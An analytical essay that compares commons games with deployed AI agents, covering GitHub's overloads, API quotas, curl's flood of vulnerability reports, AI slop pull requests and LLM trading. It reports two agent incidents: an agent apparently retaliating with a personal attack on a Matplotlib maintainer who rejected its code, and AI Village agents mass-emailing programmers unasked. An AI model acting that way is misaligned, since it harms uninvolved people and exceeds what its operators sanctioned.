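A useful study would examine a company whose agents share one API quota. Researchers would simulate that quota, run every agent configuration in the simulation with its real prompt, and record how much each one requests and how many jobs the group finishes. They would then compare these figures with the same figures from a month of the company's logs. Running the lake game on the same agents would show whether it predicts anything that the simulated quota doesn't. Wang and Navarro-Martinez's results suggest that the simulated quota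 would predict the agents' real behavior much better than the lake game would. For the same reason, the token-budget task of Paliskara and colleagues is probably a better guide to shared API budgets than any fishery game, though it too is a simulation.

Even a strong correlation would show only that agents which take more in the game also take more in deployment, not how much they take. In the donation study, only 15% of students gave nothing when the game's recipient was a charity, but about half gave nothing to the collector on campus. Similarly, a game could rank agents perfectly and still give a failure rate far above or below the one in the real service.

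## Deployed agents on code hosting, model APIs and the web

Step 4 of the argument is that nothing in deployment prevents agents from overusing shared resources. Companies that host code, sell access to models or run public websites have reported many overloads since 2024, and some of them cite AI as a cause. But servers also fail because a certificate expires or an engineer changes the wrong setting, so an outage during a boom in agents is by itself only weak evidence that agents caused it.

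### What would count as a commons failure

For a deployed system to repeat what happened at the lake, four things have to be true of the same event:

1. Several agents draw on one resource, and different people or companies run them independently.
2. Each agent's use is reasonable on its own.
3. Their total use exceeds the resource's capacity.
4. The agents had enough information to notice the problem and enough freedom to use less.

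A scraper that poses as thousands of visitors fails this test, because one operator controls all of them. A program with a bug that makes it send every request ten times also fails, because that would be unreasonable even if nobody else used the service.

Condition 4 connects an outage to the games. GovSim's fishermen know the size of the stock and choose their own catch. If a deployed agent can't see the load, or if ordinary code sends its requests, the agent doesn't have the choice that the game measures. An event that meets only the first three conditions can still do a lot of harm, but a model's results in the fishing game would not have predicted it.

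### Thirty times the capacity

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, publishes a monthly report on its outages. Developers, and now coding agents, save code changes there as commits and propose them to a project as pull requests. Both also use GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other jobs, often automatically whenever the code changes.

GitHub began work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale (*An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub 2026). According to the post, the main reason was a change in how people build software, with agent workflows accelerating sharply from the second half of December. Load also multiplies inside the site, according to the post, because one pull request can touch a dozen systems, from file storage to search and notifications. When one system slows down, queues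 lengthen, and programs that retry their requests add to the traffic.

Later figures support the claim about agents. Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by the time GitHub published *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. They reached 7.4 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that agents began 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%.

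Those numbers imply roughly 108 million pull requests in March, 18 million of them from agents, and at most 275 million in September. Agents therefore account for a little over half of the growth. People also started more pull requests, up from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million, and some of those people presumably had help from AI.

### Testing the explanation

Growth in demand doesn't show that demand caused a particular outage, and neither of the two incidents in GitHub's April post is a good example of agents overusing the site. On April 23, a software error in the merge queue, which combines waiting pull requests in order, made some merges undo earlier ones in 658 repositories. On April 27, the search system failed under heavy traffic, and GitHub said the likely cause was a botnet, a network of machines under one attacker's control.

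GitHub explained the traffic more fully in its availability report for April 2026. It came from anonymous scraping, the automated copying of web pages, designed to avoid the site's public rate limits. The scraping made up 30% of that day's search traffic but arrived within four hours, so if the other searches came in evenly, total search traffic in those hours was about three and a half times its normal level. The requests came from more than 600,000 internet addresses, but all carried matching information about the sender. This looks much more like one operator hiding behind many addresses than many agents each taking a fair share.

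GitHub's monthly reports for February, April, May, July and August 2026 describe 38 incidents. GitHub identifies excess demand or insufficient capacity as a main cause of eight, including two on the same day in February.

| Date | What became overloaded | Where the pressure came from |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 (two incidents) | The database for logins and user settings | Two client programs with a faulty update, a changed cache setting and the Monday peak |
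| April 27 | The machines that distribute search traffic | Scraping from 600,000 addresses |
| May 4 | Connections to a central database | Maintenance on a large table during the weekly peak |
| July 9 | The data service that supplies machines for Actions jobs | The busiest category of jobs |
| August 6 | Actions | A routine update that briefly removed capacity when little was spare |
| August 17 | One data center's network equipment | A new peak in traffic, then retries |
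| August 26 | A database that Actions depends on | A burst of events on top of months of growth |

The other 30 had causes such as an expired certificate, a deleted network record and an automated review that suspended the account Actions uses to log in. Load made a few of these worse. One incident in May resembled the depletion of a shared resource. Every comment thread on a pull request needs an identifying number, and one table could store only 32-bit numbers. When those ran out, nobody could start a new thread for almost four hours. GitHub then converted the table to 64-bit numbers, which expanded the supply in a way that a fishery's managers can't.

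The number of incidents doesn't follow the growth in agents' work either. GitHub had ten in April, nine in May, six in June, eight in July, five in August and two in September, while agents' pull requests multiplied. It had eight in October. These counts are crude evidence because they give a five-minute fault the same weight as one of August's long outages. But the October outage described in Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) also began with a fault, not a surge. A cloud provider's network partly failed, and unanswered calls to a database piled up until the service that assigns jobs ran out of memory.

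GitHub's August outages support the argument from commons games better than those of any other month. GitHub says the outages on August 6 and 17 were both capacity failures "at their core", and that on August 26 shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. Many independent customers were doing ordinary work and collectively exceeded a limit, so the first three conditions plausibly hold.

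Condition 4 doesn't hold. A coding agent sees only its own project and test results. It has no measurements from the network equipment in GitHub's Central US data center, and many of the jobs that strain Actions start automatically when code changes. An agent could save its work less often or run tests on its user's computer, but on August 17 it had no way to know that this would help. GitHub doesn't say how much of the peak came from agents, so the claim that they caused it is an inference from the growth figures.

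### Repeated requests from ordinary software

Several of the worst surges came from fixed programs that made no decisions. In early February, two popular applications released updates that mistakenly read more than ten times as much data from GitHub as before. The load rose gradually as people installed the updates, which made the cause hard to find. GitHub admits in *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues* that it couldn't adequately refuse traffic from misbehaving clients, partly because it had no control precise enough to block only the harmful requests.

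On August 17, retries prolonged the outage, as in the metastable failures described earlier. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, set off a retry loop in users' software. According to the newsletter Main Branch, the loop came from a bug in the code editor VS Code, and traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most services recovered at 16:36 UTC, but the service that lets users' programs log in to Copilot took until 21:02. The editor's own code was repeating the requests, so a more restrained language model would have made no difference.

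Backoff works only if its triggers cover the refusals a client receives. On May 5, GitHub started many new machines for Actions at once and hit one of its internal limits. Its software had rules for slowing down, but they didn't cover the response code that came with the refusals, so it didn't slow down. About 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

Rate limits can also cause the shared scarcity they are meant to prevent. On April 9, a bug applied one customer's rate limit to every user of Copilot's coding agent. The bug delayed about 84% of requests to start an agent, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A client update had made the problem worse by tripling or quadrupling requests to one internal service. GitHub fixed the problem by giving each installation its own credentials.

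### When agents overwrite one another

More capacity would not fix every failure of agents working on the same code. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many apparent coordination failures are concurrency errors, which occur when several processes read and change the same data at overlapping times.

In its main example, agent A reads a file and starts writing a program that uses a function in it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies the file and renames the function. Both agents have done their jobs correctly, but A's program crashes because it calls the function by its old name. Engineers call this a stale read. In a lost update, two agents copy the same file and edit different parts, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. The merge-queue fault of April 23 had a similar effect, but it was caused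 by GitHub's software, not the agents.

Databases have handled such conflicts for decades, but language models make them more likely because they are slow. An ordinary program may need a few milliseconds between reading a file and changing it, whereas an agent may think for minutes. Suppose *k* other agents each change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that the file changes while an agent thinks for *t* minutes is:

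1 − *e*^(−*kt*/10)

If an agent thinks for two minutes, the risk is 18% with one other agent and 86% with ten. For a program that needs 20 milliseconds, the risk is only about 0.03%, even with ten other agents.

The position paper cites failure rates of 41% to 87% for multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks, but it doesn't establish how many of those failures are concurrency errors. It acknowledges that current tests don't distinguish concurrency errors from failures caused by a lack of ability, and it recommends varying how often agents collide while keeping the task the same.

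Concurrency errors resemble the tragedy of the commons in that individually correct actions together produce a bad result, but they fail condition 3 because no resource runs short. Two agents can ruin each other's work on a server that is 99% idle, and an agent that halves its requests can still overwrite a file. The remedies also differ. A system can lock a file while one agent edits it, give each agent a separate copy, or check for changes before it accepts an edit. According to the paper, locks designed for databases don't transfer directly, since an agent that must restart after a conflict wastes minutes of expensive computation.

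### Limits on the use of models

Model providers face rising demand from customers who often pay a flat monthly fee. Another hour of an agent's work costs these customers nothing, but the provider pays for the computing. Each of them therefore has a reason to leave agents running overnight, much as Hardin's herdsman has a reason to add a cow.

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. It said that some people ran Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Others had shared or resold their accounts. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

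GitHub, which offers several companies' models through Copilot, briefly stopped accepting new Copilot subscriptions in 2026. The Register's article *Holy Git! Microsoft code-sharing site suffers downtime, despite move to Azure* says the company wanted to reduce the cost of its AI services and adjust its prices to changes in the model providers' policies.

These cases meet the first condition and partly meet the second, since running an agent all night is reasonable under a flat fee but reselling an account breaks the rules. Whether total use exceeded capacity is less clear, because neither company published its total load, and a provider that loses money on heavy users has a reason to limit them even if it has idle machines. The people who chose to run agents continuously had more freedom to hold back than the agents did. Customers who pay per token already have a reason to economise, and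 a quota or a higher price gives subscribers one too.

### One queue for thirty sessions

An organisation's agents usually can't see how much of their shared API limit the others have used. Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De built a proxy for this situation in a Stanford course project, *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*. (A DAG is a diagram of which steps must wait for which others.) All the organisation's sessions send their requests to the proxy, which passes them on as fast as the provider's limits allow.

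The researchers tested it on 30 sessions of a research task, each with 11 calls to a small OpenAI model. A session first made a plan, then ran five analyses in parallel, wrote a draft, ran three reviews in parallel and produced a final version. The draft could not begin until the last of the five analyses was done. So the proxy gave each request a priority of:

priority = 1/*n*

Here *n* is the number of requests the session has outstanding. When a session submits five analyses, each has a priority of 0.2. Once four finish, the last has a priority of 1 and goes ahead of other sessions' work, because a whole session is waiting for it.

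The researchers compared this rule with two common methods. In one, each session retried independently with backoff. In the other, the proxy served requests in order of arrival. They set artificially low limits on either requests or tokens. The table shows the average session time in seconds.

| Main limit and pattern of arrivals | Independent retries | In order of arrival | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
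| 20 requests a minute, steady | 745 | 729 | 479 |
| 20 requests a minute, in bursts | 601 | 648 | 421 |
| 40,000 tokens a minute, steady | 897 | 826 | 647 |
| 40,000 tokens a minute, in bursts | 870 | 720 | 594 |

The priority rule shortened the average session by 18% to 35% compared with serving requests in order. Under the request limit, independent retries led to 1,798 throttled attempts, about six times as many as either kind of queue, even though each session followed the standard advice.

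The proxy doesn't add capacity. At 20 requests a minute, 330 calls take roughly 16 minutes in any order. The average finishing time falls because some sessions finish early instead of all advancing slowly together. The slowest sessions gain much less. The time by which 95% of sessions had finished ranged from 11% shorter to 5% longer than with the simple queue.

A more elaborate version, which skipped the next request if it seemed too large for the remaining tokens and sent a smaller one instead, did worse. Its estimates were about 31% too high, so it kept skipping large requests that would have fit, and a whole session often couldn't continue without them. It averaged 932 seconds under the steady token limit.

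Yalcinkaya and colleagues also ran 200 sessions under OpenAI's normal limits of 5,000 requests and two million tokens a minute. The priority rule cut the average session time by 15% when sessions arrived in bursts and by 9% when one started every tenth of a second. When sessions started a quarter of a second apart, there was little queueing, and the rule made the average session about 5% slower.

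These sessions don't meet the first condition, because one organisation could direct all of them. They also had no information about one another. The proxy solved most of the problem without requiring any agent to limit its own use. This differs greatly from the lake, where an agent that waits its turn still has to decide how much to take.

### The developer who blamed his agents

It can be hard to tell whether agents are using up a quota. In *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026), the developer who writes the blog PHP Boy Scout says he had more than twenty agent sessions working on his projects through his personal account at GitLab, another code-hosting service. In October 2026, GitLab introduced new rate limits and began refusing requests from his account. He assumed that the agents were responsible and started giving them their own accounts.

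The sessions were idle overnight, yet GitLab refused his requests within minutes of his starting work the next morning. He had one of his agents monitor which machines were contacting GitLab and how many requests the service had counted. The machine that hosted the agents was sending only the monitoring requests, which used about 6% of the limit.

At a quarter to ten, the counter jumped from 9 to 78 in ten seconds, just after he had opened several proposed changes in his browser. Each page sends probably 25 to 35 further requests to load the discussion, the test results and so on. The limit given in the refusal was 100 requests a minute, so four clicks were enough to use most of it.

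The trace rules out the agents only for that morning, since nobody measured what they had done the previous afternoon. They had also created the work he was reviewing, so they contributed to the traffic indirectly. But without the trace, he would have recorded this as a clear case of agents exhausting a shared quota. GitHub's growth figures require the same caution, because they measure how much agents produce but don't identify which requests overloaded a particular machine.

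### Crawlers and agents on the web

Public websites receive traffic from both crawlers and agents, and both are often recorded as "AI bots". A crawler downloads a page, then follows its links to download more, at a speed set by its code. An agent opens a page because a model judges that the page may help with a user's task, and it can stop once it has an answer. A crawler's operator can choose to slow it down, but the crawler itself makes no judgments that a commons game could test.

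Most of the measured load comes from crawlers or from bots in general. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in the Wikimedia Foundation's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in caches near readers, while crawlers also request obscure pages that only its central data centers can supply.

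The extra load from crawlers leaves Wikimedia less capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of one of his debates, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour. The viewers caused that surge, but crawlers had already used part of the spare capacity.

Smaller sites pay directly for crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost the site more than $5,000. The crawler didn't check whether files had changed since its last visit. After the site blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell by about three-quarters.

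The crawlers that hit Wikimedia come closer to meeting the first three conditions than the one at Read the Docs, whose use was plainly unreasonable on its own. In both cases, the software had no information about how busy the site was and didn't account for the effect of another download. The companies that ran the crawlers could have considered both, and they paid almost nothing for the bandwidth they used. Hardin's account of incentives fits those companies quite well, but that fit isn't evidence about how language models choose.

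The scraping of GitHub's search system shows that per-visitor quotas, the usual defence, are weak against an operator with 600,000 addresses, who can stay below the quota at each one. If agents' owners learn to hide the same way, a site may not be able to ration the agents' use without also restricting anonymous people.

### Who lost when services rationed access

None of these services depended on agents to hold back voluntarily. Their owners used several other methods, which put the cost on different people.

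| Case | What limited the overuse | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub search, April 2026 | Blocks on the scraper and more machines | Everyone whose searches failed, and potentially anonymous visitors afterwards |
| GitHub Actions, August 2026 | Throttling, then more capacity | Developers whose jobs started late or not at all |
| Claude subscriptions, 2025 | A weekly quota | Subscribers who ran agents continuously |
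| Copilot, 2026 | A pause in sales and new prices | People who wanted to subscribe |
| GitLab, October 2026 | A limit per minute | Users on the Free plan, who got the new limits first |
| Sessions behind the Stanford proxy | A queue with priorities | Some of the slowest sessions |
| Read the Docs, 2024 | A block | The site, which had paid for the bandwidth, and then the crawlers' operators |

A computing service, unlike a fishery, can add capacity to spare its users from rationing. GitHub had added more than three million processor cores by the time of its post about August 17. It had also installed as much hardware as the power supply at its existing data centers allowed, so further growth depended on moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. New machines take time to arrive, and on a free or flat-rate service they don't discourage further increases in demand.

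Controls were available in most of GitHub's overloads, but engineers often had to apply them by hand after the service had begun to fail. On August 26, no automatic switch reduced the flow of incoming events when the database came under stress. Engineers set limits by hand, at first slightly too high to protect the database, and then raised them gradually as it recovered. Step 4 is therefore wrong about computing services in general, but it can be nearly right for the first hours of an outage.

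Automatic protection can work better. In its availability report for August, GitHub wrote that new overload controls for Git, the system that stores and transfers code, had let it serve 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78%. Rationing also tends to favour customers the service can identify. Logged-in users noticed nothing during an earlier surge in search traffic, according to GitHub's report for December 2025. After the April scraping, GitHub added controls that restrict anonymous traffic to protect registered users. A company's agents usually log in and pay, so they may keep access while a person browsing without an account is refused.

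## Resources without a meter: reviewers' attention and market liquidity

People supply both reviewers' attention and market liquidity, and they can withdraw them whenever they like. Nobody can measure how much more work a volunteer is willing to do for a software project, and no single company supplies all the buyers in a stock market. The owner of a computing service, by contrast, can count requests and refuse some of them.

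### Why reviewers' attention can run out

Open-source software depends on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who review proposed changes and look into reported faults. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, argue that reviewers' time and expertise are a commons in Hardin's sense. A contributor who submits unchecked AI-generated code gets the credit, while a reviewer has to check it. Developers call such low-quality AI output slop.

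Reviewers' attention renews each week, but overworked volunteers cut their hours or quit, and their replacements mostly come from within the project. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how users become occasional contributors and eventually core developers. Maintainers help newcomers along that path, so a project with few maintainers left has trouble producing more, just as a small fish population recovers slowly.

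Suppose ten volunteers can each review ten submissions a week without strain, and one quits after every month in which the load exceeds that. At 100 submissions a week, nobody quits. At 105, each volunteer has 10.5 to review, and one leaves. The other nine then have 11.7 each, and by the sixth month, still at 105 submissions a week, the five who remain have 21 each. Returning to 100 a week would no longer help, because five people can handle only 50. The quitting rule is invented, and real volunteers can also protect themselves by ignoring or refusing submissions.

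The incentives are worse than at the lake in one respect. A fisherman who helps to empty the lake loses his own future income, but someone who sends a careless report to an overworked project may never deal with that project again.

### The security reports sent to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. In 2019, the project began paying a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security vulnerability. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities before its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty in January 2026. The table is based on Stenberg's blog posts.

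| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | What curl did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Fewer than half the 2025 rate | Usually above 15% | Paid a bounty |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% | Paid until the end of January 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Double the 2025 rate, or four to five times the 2024 rate | 15–16% | Accepted reports without paying |
| July 2026 | One, by email | None assessed | Stopped accepting reports |
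| From October 26, 2026 | No figure, but "an avalanche" | No figure | Moved less serious reports to a public list |

In 2024, about 15 of every 100 reports were real vulnerabilities. In the time it had taken to receive those 100, the maintainers received more than 200 reports in 2025, of which roughly ten were real, and 400 to 500 in spring 2026, of which 60 to 80 were real. The false reports had almost disappeared, but the maintainers had more work than ever. They can close a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real one they also have to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. In May, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than he ever had and might have to reduce his hours.

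The change matters for the comparison with the lake because too many useful reports are closer to Hardin's pasture than too many worthless ones. Many of the 2025 reports were careless or dishonest, and a project can reasonably hope to stop those. The 2026 reports mostly helped curl's users. Each was worth sending, but together they were more than the maintainers could handle.

Different people also ran the same AI tools and found the same bugs. Baltes and colleagues cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable". If ten people each report the same five bugs, maintainers read 50 reports to make five fixes. Choices were correlated in the same way on the two servers, but here people decided to run the tools and send the results.

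### What slowed the reports down

Before ending the bounty, Stenberg tried several milder remedies. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI. They answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The reputation scores on HackerOne, the platform that hosted the bounty, didn't keep out bad reports.

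He decided against charging a fee because international payments and refunds would have created more work, and a fee might have kept out people with real findings. So nobody knows whether a fee would have worked for curl.

Reports fell sharply in February after curl ended its bounty, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may have caused part of the drop. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying, reports soon reached record levels, so money was evidently not needed to attract them.

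The end of the bounty also doesn't explain why their quality improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an informal poll in which maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Python, said they had noticed the same change. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation.

Closing the channel stopped the reports only while it stayed closed. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote afterwards that maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to neglected work. Paying customers kept their support throughout the month, but no other company bought a support contract to get the same protection. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

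The pause is fairly good evidence that attention can recover, as a fish stock can in a closed season, because a month of rest restored the maintainers' willingness to work. But the pause didn't reduce demand. The October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and later that month Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. The project began handling the less serious reports in public so that more people could help assess them. That might increase the supply of attention, but it also shows attackers some weaknesses before users have a fixed version.

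### Pull requests from strangers

Afroz and colleagues looked for a similar flood in pull requests to 294 widely used projects. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 and treated the difference from the forecast as the effect of AI. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, about 520 a week. For one-time contributors, the share of pull requests that maintainers accepted was 18% below the forecast.

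The 520 extra pull requests per week average fewer than two per project across the 294 projects. About 497 of them came from people who contributed more than once and only about 25 from one-time contributors. This doesn't look much like a denial-of-service attack by strangers, the comparison Afroz and colleagues make. The forecast also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025. Some projects may have been affected far more than the average, and the data end before the rapid growth of agents' work on GitHub in 2026.

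*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted only pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. It found 1,786 in 10,000 popular repositories, with a peak of 342 in May 2026. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. Maintainers accepted fewer than 1% and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The true number must be higher, because maintainers can reject slop without labelling it.

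The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent one. So at least some projects face a classic commons problem, in which many people each use a little of a shared resource.

That pattern limits what a quota per person can do. In February 2026, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to chosen collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in one project at a time. Requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's cap (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). But even if each of the 1,074 accounts had been limited to one pull request ever, across all projects, 1,074 of the 1,786 would still have arrived. GitHub's cap is much looser, because an outsider at the limit can open another request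 as soon as a maintainer closes one.

A cap may still help projects with a few very active contributors. A developer at AutoGPT, which makes software for building agents, told GitHub that the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". This is consistent with willingness to review being the scarce resource, but GitHub chose the testimonial and gave no figures for the cap's effect.

Automated tests seem to protect reviewers' attention better when software can do the checking. Pull requests to curl have to pass about 200 automated jobs before anyone spends time on them, and in January Stenberg said slop in pull requests had not been a problem there. But no such test can settle whether a strange behavior counts as a vulnerability. Of the 229 open-source practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 73% said they would probably adopt stricter automated tests, but only 39% would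 require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The survey recorded intentions, so it doesn't show which remedy works.

Some projects already rely on endorsements. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes Vouch, an experimental system in which trusted maintainers must vouch for newcomers before they can take part, and reports that the terminal program Ghostty was moving to invitation-only contributions. These measures reduce reviewers' workload immediately, but they also make it harder for strangers to become maintainers, so a project can run short of reviewers in a few years.

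### Conferences and journals

Academic reviewing also relies on unpaid attention. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth came from the field expanding, so the totals don't show how many papers AI added. The preprint server arXiv blamed AI in October 2025, when its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Its moderators had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month.

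Reviewers can respond to overload by handing the work to a model. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, had analyzed about 76,000 reviews for the ICLR conference and classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated, compared with 1% of the papers. Detection software makes mistakes, but if the figures are roughly right, authors were losing human attention, and a count of completed reviews would not show the loss because every paper still received its reviews.

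### What agents did without being told

In most of these cases, a person decided to send the report, pull request or paper, so a game that measures how much an agent chooses to take is weak evidence about that decision. Two incidents come closer to testing the agents' own choices.

The first began when Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's account then published a personal attack on him. In a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh quotes the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and open pull requests, with very little supervision, but denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh put the probability that the agent had acted on its own at 75%, that the operator had directed or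 approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had posed as an agent at 5%.

The demand for reviewers' time therefore came from the operator's instructions. The attack may have been the agent's idea, but it was retaliation against one reviewer, which has no equivalent in the fishery game. The attack could still reduce the supply of attention if it made maintainers afraid to reject code.

The second incident is a better example of overuse. At the end of 2025, the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment with several agents, told them to perform "random acts of kindness", according to Gizmodo's *Legendary dev loses his mind over AI agents unsolicited act of kindness*. The agents chose to do this by email and set out to send hundreds of unsolicited messages to famous programmers, according to AI Village's own summary, quoted by It's FOSS, another Linux news site. One message thanked Rob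 Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) includes his furious reply.

The agents pursued a goal set by people, but their chosen method used up strangers' attention. A single thank-you note is harmless, but the agents apparently gave little thought to the effect of sending hundreds, which fits step 2 of the argument from game to deployment. After recipients complained, the agents began asking for consent first. But one organisation ran all the agents and could have stopped them, so the incident doesn't show what independently owned agents would do.

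### Ten agents selling on the same signal

Market liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price. On most exchanges, it comes from an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell at once takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on.

Suppose ten agents each own 100 shares. They run on the same model, read the same news and all decide to sell immediately. Buyers have offered to take 1,800 shares, more than the 1,000 for sale. In the last column of the table, the buyers cancel two-thirds of their remaining offers after the first 300 shares have sold.

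| Price offered | Shares wanted at that price | Sold if buyers stay | Sold if buyers cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| $99.70 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| $99.40 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.00 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| $98.00 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,000 | 800 |

If the buyers stay, the agents sell all their shares at an average of $99.82, and the price falls to $99.40. If the buyers cancel, the price falls to $98.00 and 200 shares go unsold.

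Liquidity tends to vanish when sellers most need it. When everybody sells at once, buyers have good reason to cancel their orders, because the sellers may know something the buyers don't and the shares may be about to lose more value. A firm that trades on borrowed money may also have to stop buying after a loss.

The effect on liquidity depends mostly on whether the agents sell at the same time. If ten agents each sold 100 shares in one randomly chosen minute out of every ten, independently of the others, they would sell 100 shares a minute on average, and all ten would sell in the same minute about once in ten billion minutes. If they all followed one signal that appeared equally often, average sales would be the same, but all ten would sell together in one minute out of ten.

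If the list of offers is fixed, this is a congestion game, because each seller worsens the price for the others and would do better selling at a quieter time. Cancellations make it partly like a fishery, since selling now reduces the supply of buyers a moment later. But a lower price also attracts new buyers, while an empty lake doesn't refill with fish. A bank run is a closer comparison than either. The first three agents get $100 a share and the last may sell nothing, so an agent that foresees the rush has a reason to sell sooner, and better foresight could make the price fall faster.

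### The flash crash of May 2010

Markets had this problem long before language models. On May 6, 2010, a US fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

According to staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. Other buyers withdrew. Offers to buy in that futures market fell to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

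The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. Buyers still had money but needed time to decide what the contracts were worth, and the short pause was enough to start bringing them back. Fisheries recover much more slowly, so the crash was more like a server retry storm, where service returns once operators clear the queue.

One large seller started the fall, so the crash wasn't simply the result of many small users each taking a reasonable share. But it shows that trading programs can exhaust liquidity without being able to reason about the market. It also shows that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, which gives a market some protection even though no single company supplies its liquidity.

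### Language models as traders

Whether language models would make such episodes more common depends partly on whether they copy one another. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested this in a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave language models a task from earlier laboratory studies of human traders, in which each participant receives private information about an asset and can see what others have done. A trader herds when it follows the others even though its own information points the other way.

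The models herded less than people had and relied mostly on their private information. Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. The wording of the instructions mattered here, as it did in the fishery.

These results are reassuring only about herding, in which agents copy one another. In the order-book example, all ten agents sell without copying one another, because they receive the same signal and interpret it the same way. A model that never herds could therefore still sell at the same time as the others. The laboratory task gives traders separate pieces of information, but real agents that read the same news at the same moment may all have the same information.

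*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues, addresses similarity more directly, using a trading game in which people often push an asset's price far above its known value before it crashes. Groups of language models mostly kept the price close to that value and produced much smaller bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's. Agreement about the right price keeps a market steady in calm conditions. But a trade needs a buyer and a seller, and if traders all lower their estimates at once, there may be nobody willing to buy.

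Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) simulates a fuller market, with a working order book, dividends, and agents with different strategies and information. Some agents look for underpriced shares, some follow price trends, and others act as market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell. The agents kept to the strategies in their prompts, and the simulated market showed bubbles and slow reactions to news, as real markets do.

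Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead to correlated trading. Varying the instructions might reduce this risk, since his agents behaved differently when given different instructions. A trading firm can vary its own agents' prompts but can't make its competitors choose different models or instructions, and each competitor has a reason to use whatever has recently made the most money.

### What financial authorities have said

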